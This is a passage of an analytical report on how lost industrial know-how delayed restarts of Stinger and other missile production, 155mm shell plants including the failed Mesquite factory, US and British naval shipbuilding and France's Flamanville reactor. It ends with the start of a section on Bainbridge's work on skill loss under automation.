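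Skilled labour was also short. Workers build the Stinger largely by hand, down to fitting the nose cone, and most of those who knew how had retired. Much of Raytheon's remaining workforce had trained on newer missiles such as the Tomahawk. Retired employees came back to teach, and staff fetched old test equipment from warehouses. Even so, Kremer said in 2023 that the first missiles would take about 30 months, largely because of the time needed to set up the factory and train people. Raytheon could not automate the hand work without redesigning the whole seeker and recertifying the weapon.

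A lack of money did not hold up production. The Department of Defense received extra funds on 1 May 2022, placed an order within 20 days and awarded Raytheon a $624 million contract by the end of the month. GovCon Wire, a contracting news site, says the contract covered 1,300 missiles, while Defense One puts the order at 1,700. The contract also paid for engineering, test equipment and the replacement of obsolete components, so dividing its value by the number of missiles would overstate what each one cost to build. The original estimate was that production could resume in 2023, but Raytheon and the department later said they expected no deliveries before mid-2026.

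Some of the missiles have probably arrived, but the evidence is weak. UNIAN's *США заново вчаться виробляти ПЗРК Stinger, який раптом знову став потрібен*, a Ukrainian news agency's summary of a Military Watch Magazine article, dates the first deliveries to 2026 but gives no number. Work under the 2022 contract was due to end on 30 June 2026. A week later, Raytheon's parent company, RTX (2026), announced a plan to double Stinger production but didn't say how many missiles it had delivered.

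The four-year wait was longer than the average of roughly three years for the aircraft restarts RAND studied, even though the product is far smaller. Nobody outside Raytheon can say how much of that time went into relearning the work, because the company was training people while redesigning electronics, and the redesign would have been necessary even if every assembler had stayed.

The restart also depended on timing. A retired employee who was 72 in 2023 would have been about 53 when the United States last bought Stingers. If the gap had lasted ten years longer, Raytheon might have found very few retirees who could teach the work.

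Orders have since become steadier. The Army placed a $126 million contract in September 2024, and Army Recognition's *New US $580M Stinger order signals long-term commitment to allied air-defense resilience* reports another in September 2025 that extends production through 2031. RTX also plans to build Stingers in Europe. The German company Diehl Defence will make the guidance section, and final assembly will take place in the Netherlands. Diehl made Stinger parts in the past, so it too will be trying to restart production.

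### Four missiles compared

In a 2025 study, Loidolt examines why the output of some American missiles rose quickly after 2022 while that of others barely increased. In September 2024, the Department of Defense published a list of production increases alongside the $5.3 billion it had invested in capacity. The list cannot show that the investment caused the increases, because it omits weapons that also received money but whose output did not rise.

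Loidolt therefore compared four guided weapons whose results differed: the Stinger; the Javelin, a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile; GMLRS, a guided artillery rocket with a range of about 70 kilometres; and PAC-3 MSE, the most advanced interceptor for the Patriot air defence system. The United States had given all four to Ukraine before 2024, and officials or manufacturers had said they wanted to speed up production of each. The Army managed all of them, so differences between the armed services cannot explain the results.

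| Weapon | First fielded or fired | Orders before 2022 | Production rate, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stinger | 1981 | No American purchase for 18 years, occasional foreign orders | No new American missiles delivered |
| Javelin | 1996 | American and foreign orders together needed to reach the minimum sustaining rate | Up 14% |
| GMLRS | 2005 | More than 26,000 rockets, 2017–2021 | Up 40% |
| PAC-3 MSE | 2015 | More than 1,000 interceptors, 2015–2021 | Up more than 100% |

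Loidolt gives the GMLRS rate in 2024 as 14,000 a month, but this must be a mistake for 14,000 a year, since American and foreign orders over the previous five years totaled about 26,000.

The Javelin is the most useful of the four cases for judging how far a country can rely on a warm line. The Army needed other services' orders and foreign sales to reach even the minimum sustaining rate, the lowest output at which the line can keep going. Early in the war, analysts estimated that the United States had given away about a third of its Javelins and would need roughly five years to replace them at the existing rate. The manufacturer planned to double production, which it thought might take a couple of years. The Army ordered more than 2,000 missiles in May 2022 and 1,800 more that September, and in 2023 it signed a three-year contract worth up to $7 billion.

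Yet output rose by only 14 percent in two years, and according to Army data the line's maximum rate fell after the invasion. The company that made the rocket motors had its own supply problems. Solid rocket motors have almost no civilian buyers, and by one estimate about 1,000 lower-tier suppliers provide their materials and components. The Javelin line was also short of workers, tooling and test equipment. Lockheed Martin (2025), one of the missile's two makers, announced that the line had begun using new tooling and test equipment earlier that year, about three years after the invasion. Loidolt's comparison ends in 2024, so it does not include any benefit from that equipment.

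Before the war, the GMLRS programme had bought a lifetime's supply of the special chips in the rocket's guidance set, and the Army had drawn up a list of parts that were becoming obsolete. By 2021 the manufacturer was already bringing in a second maker of rocket motors. Even so, motors remained scarce, and at the end of 2023 the Army still had to update the guidance set and resume production of the containers that hold the rockets.

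The managers of the PAC-3 MSE interceptor kept a "product road map" to control when it would need redesigning, and considered the risk of obsolescence when they chose parts. Lockheed began expanding the factory in 2019 and finished in late 2022, just as demand jumped. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, the company had planned to reach 500 interceptors a year, and it got to 550 earlier than it had projected.

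Loidolt concludes that orders and investments made before the crisis, rather than the emergency measures, explain the different results. The Department of Defense placed contracts quickly for all four weapons, so slow contracting does not explain the difference. The dates also support his conclusion, because emergency money voted in 2022 cannot have started a factory expansion in 2019. He is less convincing on whether the weapons received similar emergency support. He reports $78 million for Javelin's production base and $755 million for PAC-3 MSE, but the larger sum may include missiles as well as factories, so the figures do not settle the question.

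The PAC-3 MSE factory is also a doubtful example of a surge. If the company had already planned to make 500 interceptors a year, most of the increase would have happened without the war. The case is good evidence that expanding a factory takes several years, but weaker evidence that a busy factory can respond to sudden demand.

The age of the weapons, rather than their order history, could also explain the pattern. Production of the newest of the four grew fastest, the oldest did not restart in time, and the other two fell between them in order of age. A newer missile is likely to contain fewer discontinued parts, whatever its order history. If newer electronics are easier to buy, that would help explain why production of an advanced, chip-laden interceptor doubled while the simpler Javelin lagged, which Loidolt found surprising. Four cases cannot separate the effect of age from that of past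 orders, especially since armies tend to buy new weapons and stop buying old ones.

Loidolt acknowledges that the four weapons are not a random sample or perfectly comparable, and that orders alone may not be enough to expand production. In the two successful cases, orders came with new buildings, stocks of chips or extra suppliers. The study therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a line can expand faster if it has been producing in quantity and its managers have dealt with its weakest suppliers than if it has barely been running.

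In May 2026 Loidolt recommended using foreign sales to even out American orders and letting the Department of Defense stockpile slow-to-make materials before it orders the finished weapon. The Stinger's history suggests that the foreign orders would have to be regular, because its production line had stopped between foreign orders and those orders had not kept its parts in production. The department was still a long way from this kind of planning in November 2026, when GAO found no overall plan connecting munitions production and funding to what the armed forces needed, according to *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns* (Peck, 2026).

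### Where shell production gets stuck

The standard American artillery shell, 155 millimetres in diameter, is much simpler than a missile, and American plants never stopped making it. The Army's plant in Scranton, Pennsylvania, has made metal parts for weapons continuously since 1963, according to *Projectile and Mortar Metal Parts* by General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems, which runs the plant. The effort since 2022 has therefore consisted of expanding lines that were already running and building one new factory.

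A metal parts plant forges the shell's body from hot steel, shapes the nose, then heat-treats, machines, coats and tests the body. Another plant fills it with explosive, usually TNT, then assembles and packs the shell. To fire it, a gun crew also needs a fuze, a primer and a propellant charge, which drives the shell out of the barrel. Different factories often make these components, according to *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję. Produkcja 155 mm wciąż daleko od celu*, an article on the Polish defence news site Portal Obronny. Once stocks run out, the output of complete rounds cannot exceed that of the slowest factory.

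The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026), published in July, assessed how well the Army had expanded this system. The Army had made about 14,000 rounds a month before the invasion and was supposed to reach 100,000 by October 2025. In March 2026 it was making 36,000. Military Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (2026) quotes the Inspector General's conclusion that metal bodies were the limiting factor for reaching 100,000.

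The table shows each plant's monthly output of metal bodies, as given in Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal*. General Dynamics runs all three American plants, and IMT runs the Canadian one.

| Plant | Planned per month | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
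| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

Mesquite accounts for a little more than half of the shortfall of 55,000 shell bodies, and Scranton for more than a third. Scranton's buildings are over a century old, and problems with upgrading its equipment reduced output. Its workers had decades of unbroken practice, but the plant reached less than half its target. Modernising a line while it is running can evidently be difficult even when the workers have kept their know-how.

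The plants made about 10,000 more shell bodies in a month than the Army made finished rounds. Some bodies may have been waiting for the next stage, but filling and assembly were also behind schedule. The Army expects to be able to fill and pack 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, after modernising a plant in Iowa and adding new ones in Kansas and Arkansas. The Kansas plant has opened, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility*. If the Army meets that date, the supply of metal bodies will limit output more than filling and packing will.

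The supply of explosives could also limit shell production. The Army has awarded a $435 million contract for a TNT factory to a company founded as the American offshoot of Repkon, the Turkish manufacturer that supplied Mesquite's machines. The company, now called Paligen, says it and Repkon are wholly separate.

Output was still at 36,000 in July 2026, according to an Army representative cited by Portal Obronny. The Army then expected Scranton, Wilkes-Barre and Ingersoll to reach a combined 71,000 bodies a month by September, according to Vandiver, a reporter for the military newspaper Stars and Stripes. That would have meant raising monthly output by about 25,000 in half a year, more than the Army's monthly output of finished rounds had risen over the previous four years.

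The Army spent $4.5 billion on producing these shells between February 2022 and September 2025. Donations to Ukraine, foreign sales, training and testing reduced American stocks by more than 3.6 million rounds during the war. Replacing them would take more than eight years at 36,000 a month, or three years at 100,000 a month, even if nobody fired or sold any of the new ones.

### Why the Mesquite plant failed

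The Army expected nearly a third of its shell bodies to come from the new factory in Mesquite, near Dallas, which General Dynamics owns and runs. The factory opened in May 2024, but by March 2026 it had not made any bodies that met the contract's specifications.

General Dynamics could have copied the method it used at Scranton, where large presses forge very hot steel into shape. The investigative news organisation ProPublica reports that the company instead proposed machines from Repkon, which add a step called flow-forming, in which a fast-spinning machine squeezes and rolls out the metal. The machines could in principle make shells of several sizes. Repkon also had a production line available, whereas General Dynamics would have had to buy conventional machines separately.

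Repkon had designed that line for the M107, a shell from 1958. The Army wanted the newer M795, which is longer and slightly heavier and uses a different steel. Four former company and Army officials told ProPublica that the equipment had never been used to make the M795. Repkon said other countries were using its machines to make the M107 but, citing its customers' privacy, would not let the Americans inspect those lines.

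The Army went ahead in November 2022, ordering three production lines although the company had proposed one. It did not first require a demonstration of the whole process, and told ProPublica that formal testing was impossible until all the machinery was in place. *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026) quotes the Inspector General's explanation that the Army thought adapting available equipment would be faster than obtaining a new M795 line. Army officials called the project a "high-risk, high-reward opportunity". They had recommended General Dynamics because it had made the same parts at Scranton for 20 years.

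That experience was with a different process. Former workers at Mesquite said they had to hit the presses with sledgehammers, and that the presses still misshaped nearly every shell. Flow-forming machines often cracked the steel, and robot arms dropped it, struck other equipment and caught fire. General Dynamics missed its first milestones within seven months of signing the contract. By August 2025, when the Army halted work on two of the three lines, the company had missed eight deadlines.

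ProPublica based its account on interviews with 36 current and former employees of the company, the Army, the Pentagon and the White House, as well as internal documents, photographs and videos. Many of the people interviewed spoke anonymously, and the details of life inside the factory come mainly from a dozen former workers. General Dynamics said that the reporting "fundamentally mischaracterizes the circumstances" but did not specify any errors when ProPublica asked. The company had told the Inspector General that it met or exceeded requirements. The executive who proposed the Repkon machines still says they were a good option and the fastest one available.

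The Inspector General found, independently of the workers' accounts, that the plant had produced no acceptable bodies, and the Army agreed. The company's claim to have met requirements is hard to reconcile with that finding, unless the company meant narrower obligations.

The Inspector General puts the cost of the plant at $469 million, while the Army told ProPublica that the failure had cost $533 million. Later payments may explain part of the $64 million difference. In December 2025, for example, the government paid the company $26.3 million for the two halted lines. ProPublica also gives a figure of nearly $600 million, which is what the contracts would have been worth if the company had completed them. None of these sums includes the $200 million that General Dynamics has since promised to spend on repairing the project.

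Five former workers also told ProPublica that Repkon refused to share passwords needed to control important equipment. Workers would sometimes see a machine moving by itself and realise that somebody in Turkey was operating it. Two said that employees had torn out hardware to cut off this remote access. Repkon did not respond to ProPublica's questions, and the Army said it had no evidence of sabotage or spying.

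There could be an ordinary explanation, since a supplier still installing complicated machinery may want to protect its designs or stop untrained people from damaging the equipment. But workers also said that Repkon would answer few questions about flow-forming. If their accounts are right, General Dynamics had the machines in its building while much of the knowledge of how to run them stayed with Repkon. General Dynamics staff would have found it hard to learn the process even on working machines.

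Mesquite is not a simple case of lost know-how, because General Dynamics was using a process that was new to it. At Wilkes-Barre, the same company made 21,000 shell bodies a month, as planned.

A shortage of expertise may still have contributed. Four former officials told ProPublica that the teams sent to Turkey had too few experts who could spot defects in the machinery. The United States had only one domestic producer of shell bodies in 2022, so probably few people outside that company could judge a new way of making them. Haste also mattered, since the Army awarded the work without competition and began it before settling the final terms.

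General Dynamics is now replacing most of the Repkon equipment with traditional machines like those at Scranton. It has also brought in Deterrence, a three-year-old company that promises to add AI to the factory and has never held a Pentagon contract. The revised plan is for two lines making 20,000 bodies a month, with production starting in 2027. Other suppliers would make another 9,000 a month by December 2028. The Inspector General objected that the Army had not explained how a plant that had made no acceptable bodies would reach its planned rate.

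## Case reports from naval shipbuilding and reactor construction

General Dynamics could go back to conventional forging at Mesquite because it had never stopped forging shells at Scranton. In American and British shipbuilding and French reactor construction, however, the whole industry shrank. Designers, craftsmen, inspectors and suppliers left in the same years, so companies could not simply hire replacements from one another. Birkler's caution about scattered workforces applies to these cases.

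The builders in these cases were also trying to build new designs or to build more than before, often under new management. Official inquiries name lost skill as one cause of their troubles, but it is hard to tell how much of the delay this loss caused.

### The decline of American shipyards

After World War II, American yards could seldom match foreign prices for merchant ships. The federal government paid part of the difference until it stopped funding new subsidies in 1981. Orders for large merchant ships then almost disappeared. In *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding*, testimony to Congress for GAO, Oakley (2026) calls the surviving commercial industry atrophied, with little extra capacity for government ships. Naval yards therefore have few places to find trained welders and pipefitters when their work increases.

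Naval orders have also been uneven. *Challenges Facing the Navy's and Coast Guard's Shipbuilding Programs* (Labs, 2026), testimony from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), reports that the Navy generally ordered three destroyers a year in the early 2000s. It then stopped buying the Arleigh Burke class to make way for a new type, the Zumwalt, and ordered only four destroyers from 2006 to 2010. The yards bought tools and trained workers for the Zumwalt, but the Navy gave up on it after three ships and went back to the Arleigh Burke, so the yards had to restart lines they had only recently closed.

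The number of suppliers has fallen. About 70 percent of the firms that make critical submarine components have no competitor, and a sole supplier may struggle to produce more if the Navy increases its orders.

Orders have since recovered, and the yards have more work than they can finish on time. The tonnage of naval ships under construction grew by 80 percent between 2014 and 2024. The Congressional Budget Office spreads each ship's weight over the years it takes to build, so slower building would not by itself raise this figure.

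### Delays and the workforce

Most types of naval ship now take much longer to build than they did before 2010, as CBO's figures show:

| Type of ship | Earlier build time | Current build time |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carrier | 8 years | 11 years |
| Attack submarine | 6 years | 10 years |
| Destroyer | 5 years | 9 years |
| Amphibious assault ship | 5 years | 9 years |
| Combat logistics ship | 4 years | 5 years |

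Logistics ships, which carry fuel and supplies, are large but fairly simple, and their build time has grown least. A shortage of skilled workers could explain this, since new workers can handle simple jobs sooner than difficult ones. Late design changes could also explain it, since they affect complicated warships more.

The Navy's most serious shortfall is in nuclear attack submarines. For most of the past decade it ordered two Virginia-class boats a year, but over the past two years the yards have produced an average of only 1.1 a year. Labs puts the average delay at four years past the original contract dates. The yards are also building the larger Columbia-class missile submarines, and the Navy eventually wants one of these a year. The first is at least 18 months late, according to Oakley.

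Destroyers are falling further behind as well. In 2025, GAO found that ships of the current Arleigh Burke version were 8 to 33 months late. A year later, the range was 22 to 58 months. The Navy resumed ordering these destroyers in 2010, so know-how lost during the break before then can hardly explain why the delays have grown so much recently. The shipyards may instead have lost experience while production continued, as Benkard thought Lockheed had.

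Labs thinks workforce problems are probably the largest of several causes. A generation of experienced workers has retired or soon will, and many of their replacements don't stay. Voluntary departures have recently fallen to less than 10 percent a year at Bath Iron Works (destroyers) and Electric Boat (submarines), and to about 15 percent at Ingalls (destroyers and amphibious ships). If every worker were equally likely to leave, a yard losing 15 percent a year would lose about three-quarters of its original workers in the nine years it takes to build a destroyer. New recruits probably leave more often than veterans, so the loss of experience should be smaller than that, but many workers will still leave before a ship they started is finished.

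Low pay is part of the reason shipyards struggle to recruit and keep workers. Navy officials told GAO that newer workers leave for jobs with similar wages and less physical strain. Raises seem to help. One shipbuilder told GAO that recruitment and retention improved after the Navy funded higher wages in 2025. But higher wages at one yard can draw scarce workers from another without adding to their number. A yard building Coast Guard ships lost several workers within two weeks to a nearby yard that had raised its pay with the Navy's help.

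The Department of Defense has invested more than $10 billion in the submarine industry since fiscal year 2018, partly in training and new suppliers. Navy officials told GAO that reaching the production goal would take significantly more money, but they could not say how much. Labs sees signs that the money is making the industry less dependent on single suppliers, though submarine output has not yet risen.

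Icebreaker production has had a much longer gap. The United States last built a heavy icebreaker in the 1970s, and that ship entered service five years after Congress funded it. The next one, the polar security cutter, will take at least ten years. The Coast Guard ordered the first two of a new class of medium icebreakers from a yard in Finland, whose companies build about 60 percent of the world's icebreakers. Oakley says the government let construction of the heavy icebreaker begin before the design was complete, which contributed to a nine-year delay in delivering the first ship. The gap of several decades is another plausible cause.

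### The Constellation frigate

The Navy made the same mistake with the Constellation-class frigate, a small warship. In 2018 and 2019, according to Breaking Defense, officials repeatedly assured lawmakers that adapting a ship already in service would greatly reduce the risk of delays and overruns. Fincantieri Marinette Marine, an Italian-owned yard in Wisconsin, won the contract in 2020 with an adaptation of the Italian FREMM frigate.

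The Navy's requirements then eliminated much of that advantage. By 2021 the new frigate was 24 feet longer than its parent design and had grown by about 500 tons, according to The War Zone's *Navy’s New Constellation Class Frigate Is A Mess*. In October 2023 the yard reported that the ship's weight had risen more than 10 percent above its June 2020 estimate. GAO attributed the increase to the incomplete design and to underestimating the work of adapting a foreign ship to the Navy's needs.

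Construction of the first frigate started in 2022. GAO's *Navy Frigate* (2024) found that major design problems had stalled the work. More than 18 months after construction began, the functional design was still unstable, so the yard could not rely on the detailed drawings it needed to build each section. The functional design was only 87 percent complete in September 2025. Two months later the Navy cancelled four of the six ships it had ordered. The first of the remaining two had been due in April 2026 but will not join the fleet before 2029.

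An unreleased Navy chart attributed much of the problem to the Marinette yard's difficulty in hiring and keeping experienced workers, gCaptain reported. North State Journal's *Warship production worst in quarter century; labor shortage, Navy cited as cause* describes one newcomer to shipbuilding, a welder who had spent years making parts for garbage trucks before he retrained for the yard.

Changing requirements and late design explain the frigate's standstill better than lost craft skills do. Even better welders could not have built the ship without reliable drawings, although a shortage of welders would have slowed the work once those existed. Marinette had been building littoral combat ships for the Navy, so its workers had recent experience of warships. The frigate's programme manager blamed some of the delay on a failure to understand how complex the adaptation would be, according to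 Defense Daily's *Frigate Manager Says Design To Finish This Year*.

In 2020, the Navy may have lacked people who could see that its changes to the frigate amounted to a largely new ship. This is speculation, but Britain's Ministry of Defence is known to have cut this kind of expertise before it ordered the Astute submarines.

### Astute and the gap after Vanguard

Britain built 26 nuclear submarines in the three decades after its first, nearly all at Barrow in north-west England. More than 13,000 people worked at the yard in those years. The Astute class was to follow the Vanguard missile submarines. RAND's *Learning from Experience* (2011), written for the Ministry of Defence, traces what went wrong with the Astute programme, using earlier reports and interviews with managers and yard staff.

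The gap was longer for some jobs than for others. Barrow laid the keel of the last Vanguard boat in February 1993 and that of Astute in January 2001, so the people who start a hull had waited nearly eight years. The test crews had gone about ten years without commissioning a nuclear submarine, and about 17 without commissioning the first of a class. The designers had gone almost 20 years without a new submarine to design.

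Employment at the Barrow yard fell to about 3,000. Most of those who left were craftsmen, but many designers and engineers also retired or changed careers. The yard designed and built surface ships in the meantime, which kept some people in work but prepared them poorly for work on the crowded interior of a nuclear submarine. When the Astute contract arrived, the remaining designers were also working on an oil-supply ship and amphibious ships. The builders had planned to reuse many parts from older submarines, but most were no longer available because the suppliers had left when orders stopped.

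The government gave up much of its own expertise in the same period. The Ministry of Defence had produced the initial designs itself, with the Navy and hundreds of engineers, and kept about 50 people at the yard to check the work. For Astute, it made the main contractor responsible for the design, adopted a policy of "eyes on, hands off" and left four people at Barrow. It had assumed its skilled staff would move to industry as government shrank, but many had already retired or gone into other fields.

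GEC Marconi, which had never designed a submarine, agreed in March 1997 to design the Astute class and build the first three boats for a fixed maximum price. Its design team worked at Farnborough, in the south of England, and did not include the Barrow designers who had worked on Vanguard. The Barrow yard changed owners three times in less than five years, and many of its experienced project managers left.

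New design software added to the delay. The ministry expected three-dimensional computer models to save a lot of labour, but the software needed extensive changes before anyone could use it to design a submarine, and Britain had few designers who knew how to use it. To keep to the contract schedule, the yard began construction with very little of the design complete. The contract also paid for milestones such as the volume of pipe installed. Workers fitted pipes, cables and vents before the design had settled, then had to rip some of them out.

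Barrow had also lost much of its knowledge of how to organise and carry out submarine construction. Its craftsmen had traditionally worked from drawings with little detail, using long experience to decide how to build what the drawings showed. The new software produced drawings that specified the steps. Workers had to learn to follow these drawings, and designers had to adapt the drawings to the workers. This change would have caused some disruption even in a yard that had never stopped building submarines.

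In August 2002, more than five years after the contract, a review found that the programme was more than three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget.

### Electric Boat's help and the later submarines

In 2003 the Ministry of Defence turned to Electric Boat, the American submarine builder. About 100 of its designers and managers worked on Astute, roughly a dozen of them at Barrow and the rest in the United States over a secure data link. They set up the design software properly and helped produce the detailed drawings. They also taught the yard's staff to fit out each ring of the hull while it stood on end, before joining the rings. An Electric Boat employee eventually became Astute's project director at Barrow.

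Electric Boat had these skills because the United States had gone ahead with its expensive Seawolf submarine after the Cold War. Britain had dropped a similarly ambitious design and started again on a cheaper one, a change that RAND estimates added a decade to its gap. As with the laser builders Collins studied, much of the missing knowledge came from people still doing the work. Britain was fortunate that a close ally had kept such people employed and was willing to share them.

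The American help came with other changes, so its effect is hard to measure. In December 2003 the ministry renegotiated the contract and removed the price ceiling. GEC's successor, BAE Systems, moved the design team to Barrow. The ministry also took back some responsibility for the design and later had more than 30 people at the yard.

By 2009 the first Astute submarine was 57 months late and the contract was £1.35 billion, or 53 percent, above its original price, according to UK National Audit Office figures quoted by RAND. Some of the increase was unrelated to submarine skills. Inflation was higher than the contract had assumed, and Barrow won less surface-ship work than BAE expected, so the Astute programme had to cover more of the yard's overheads.

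The second boat, Ambush, gives mixed evidence on how quickly the yard relearned. It took more than seven years from keel-laying to launch, compared with about six and a half for Astute. The final stage was quicker, as the Royal Navy commissioned Ambush in March 2013, about two years after launch, compared with more than three years for Astute. During that stage on Astute, an oil pump failure had damaged the bearings of two turbine generators. But several people told RAND that the yard was not yet applying lessons from the first boat to the next ones.

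The fourth boat, Audacious, took much longer than either. The Barrow yard laid its keel in 2009, and the Royal Navy commissioned it in 2021. We can't tell from these dates whether the workers were forgetting again, because a yard moves people between boats and a government can slow deliveries to spread the cost. Labour hours for each boat would be better evidence. Falling costs would not answer the question either, since some of the savings RAND reports for the fourth and later boats came from using fewer parts and simplifying several systems.

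RAND criticizes both the ministry and the contractor for not allowing for the time and money needed to rebuild the industry. It does not conclude that Britain should have avoided the gap at any price. Building submarines the country did not need might have cost more than the delays.

### Flamanville 3

The French electricity company EDF decided in May 2006 to build a new type of reactor, the EPR, at Flamanville in Normandy. It expected construction to cost €3.3 billion and take 54 months. EDF poured the first concrete in December 2007 and connected the reactor to the grid in December 2024, about 12 years late. By then its estimate of the construction cost, excluding interest, had reached €13.2 billion in 2015 prices.

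In 2019, with the Flamanville reactor still unfinished, EDF's chairman asked Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA, to find out why. His report, *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville* (Folz, 2019), drew on EDF's internal documents and about 70 interviews. He found a general loss of skills. Work on France's previous reactors had begun between 1984 and 1991, some 16 to 24 years before Flamanville, and since then many specialists had retired and others had fallen out of practice.

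EDF and its suppliers had continued to maintain the existing reactors, with major inspections every ten years, but this had not preserved their construction skills. Overhaul work had preserved more of aircraft makers' production skills, probably because overhauling an aircraft involves many of the same tasks as assembling one. Inspecting a finished reactor gives people little practice in running a huge building site or making a reactor vessel.

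Folz describes a loss of know-how at every level. EDF had become worse at managing large projects, and its design offices sometimes issued specifications that nobody could meet. At Framatome, which made the main reactor components, one factory had been short of work for so long that its skills had badly deteriorated. Inspectors had so much paperwork that they paid too little attention to the manual work they were supposed to check.

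Welding was a particular weakness, and qualified welders were scarce. Inspectors passed the welds on the brackets for the reactor building's overhead crane, but those welds later turned out to have many defects. EDF lost more than a year because it had to order new brackets, designed to be easier to weld, from another company. In 2010 the manufacturer found defects in 80 percent of the welds that joined fittings to the lid of the reactor vessel, and it did not finish the repairs until 2015.

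The most damaging fault involved the main steam pipes. EDF had promised exceptionally high quality for these welds, because its safety case assumed that the pipes could not break. In 2017 it announced that welds made between 2013 and 2016 fell short of that standard. About 50 were fairly accessible, but eight lay where the pipes passed through the reactor's containment walls. EDF first tried to justify leaving the eight as they were, then proposed repairing them after the reactor started. The French nuclear safety authority rejected both ideas. The French Senate's inquiry, *Les soudures de l'EPR de Flamanville*, attributed the defects partly to a loss of industrial skills.

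Folz gives at least as much attention to other causes, beginning with the original 54-month schedule. In EDF's previous series of reactors, the first took 142 months from first concrete to fuel loading and the last took 98. EDF would almost certainly have missed its target even without any loss of know-how. But it did not load fuel at Flamanville until May 2024, after about 197 months, so the unrealistic schedule explains only part of the delay.

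The design was also far from finished at first concrete. Managers thought that 40 percent of the engineering was done, or 2 million of 5 million hours. The total eventually passed 20 million hours, so they had probably completed only about a tenth. As the design developed, EDF made some 4,500 changes, many of which meant redoing finished work.

Weak project control made these problems harder to manage. EDF had no full-time project director until 2015, and at the start it had no common schedule with its contractors. New safety rules for pressure equipment took effect when factories were already making the parts, and the authorities took years to decide how to apply them.

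EDF tried to break down the extra cost by cause, using a 2015 estimate. By then, contract costs had risen from €2.8 billion to about €8.35 billion, and engineering costs from €500 million to about €2.15 billion.

| Cause | Share of extra contract cost | Share of extra engineering cost |
|---|---|---|
| More materials and wider scope | 35% | 27% |
| Regulation | 12% | 20% |
| Delay | 15% | 44% |
| Mishaps and first-of-a-kind problems | 38% | 9% |

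The table has no separate row for lost skill. If lost skill had caused every mishap and delay, it would account for a little over half of the combined overrun at that date. It surely didn't cause them all, because any builder would have had some trouble with its first reactor of this type. But that share isn't a firm upper limit, since a more experienced company might also have estimated the materials correctly.

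China built two reactors of the same design at Taishan and loaded their fuel after 102 and 108 months. It had been building nuclear plants steadily for about 20 years and had plenty of qualified welders, but both reactors still took about twice as long as planned and cost roughly 60 percent more. The comparison suggests that a practised workforce can save years, but Taishan had other advantages. Construction there started almost two years after Flamanville, and the builders could learn from problems at Flamanville and at an earlier EPR in Finland. They also had more space on the site, could borrow parts from the second reactor to limit delays to the first, and kept the same managers throughout.

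### Weighing the explanations

Much of the trouble began when low orders led workers and suppliers to leave. Low orders also caused problems after work resumed. At Flamanville, for example, some contractors thought it unreasonable to hire or invest for a single reactor with no others in prospect. But low orders are a weak direct explanation for the recent delays at American shipyards, which have grown while the yards had more work.

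Wages are one reason American yards struggle to keep recruits until they become skilled. Neither RAND nor Folz presents pay as an important cause in Britain or France, which were short of designers, managers and welders with recent experience.

The most consistent problem is starting construction before the design is finished, as happened with Constellation, Astute, Flamanville and the American icebreaker. GAO has found that builders of large commercial ships usually complete the design first and deliver within about four years of the contract. Design problems are a less convincing explanation for the slow construction of Virginia-class submarines and Arleigh Burke destroyers, because both programmes are long established and American yards used to build these vessels much faster.

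The best direct evidence of forgetting includes the poor welding and inspection in France and Barrow's difficulty in planning, building and testing a submarine. Forgetting may also have contributed to the bad decisions, since experienced managers would probably have resisted building from incomplete drawings. But inexperience only partly excuses those decisions, because EDF and the US Navy had the information they needed and did not act on it. EDF had records of how long its own reactors had taken, and GAO had been urging the Navy since 2009 to finish designs before starting construction.

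These cases cannot isolate the effect of forgetting, because too many things changed at once. Barrow and EDF returned to work on new designs, unlike most of the aircraft makers in RAND's restart data. American yards were losing experienced workers while taking on more work. Taishan and Flamanville make a useful comparison because they used the same reactor design, but the two projects differed in many other ways.

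The people explaining the failures also had their own interests. A navy can blame a yard's workforce for a delay caused by the navy's own design changes, and a contractor can seek more orders by arguing that its skills will otherwise disappear. Folz recommended a stable, long-term programme of new French reactors, which would suit the company that commissioned him. His account of the welding still has independent support, because the safety authority had separately refused to accept the worst of the welds.

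## Experiments and surveys on human skill when AI does the work

Britain's submarine builders and France's reactor builders got out of practice because orders stopped. Automation can have the same effect in a busy factory, where production continues but people no longer do the work. Researchers have begun to test whether AI has this effect, mostly by studying doctors and programmers. Some have measured whether people lose skills they have, and others whether people fail to learn new ones.

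### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described both problems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about process plants, where operators run a continuous industrial process from a control room. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails.

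An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that this skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent a long time only watching the machine may perform like a beginner. The operator also has to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual.

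Someone who has only been watching also knows less about the current state of the plant. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In an emergency, a person taking over from a computer has no time for this.

People build the knowledge needed to diagnose faults by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge thought classroom teaching alone was a poor substitute for this practice. The first automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and she reported concern that later operators could not be expected to have the same skills.

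She proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, failing that, training them on simulators, although nobody can program a simulator with a fault they have not foreseen. She concluded that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice. At one plant she knew of, the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present.

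Bainbridge offered few measurements and no estimate of how fast operators lose their skill. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) used case studies from three fields to look for places where the problems Bainbridge described persisted. A plant manager could not use either work to determine how much practice operators need.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

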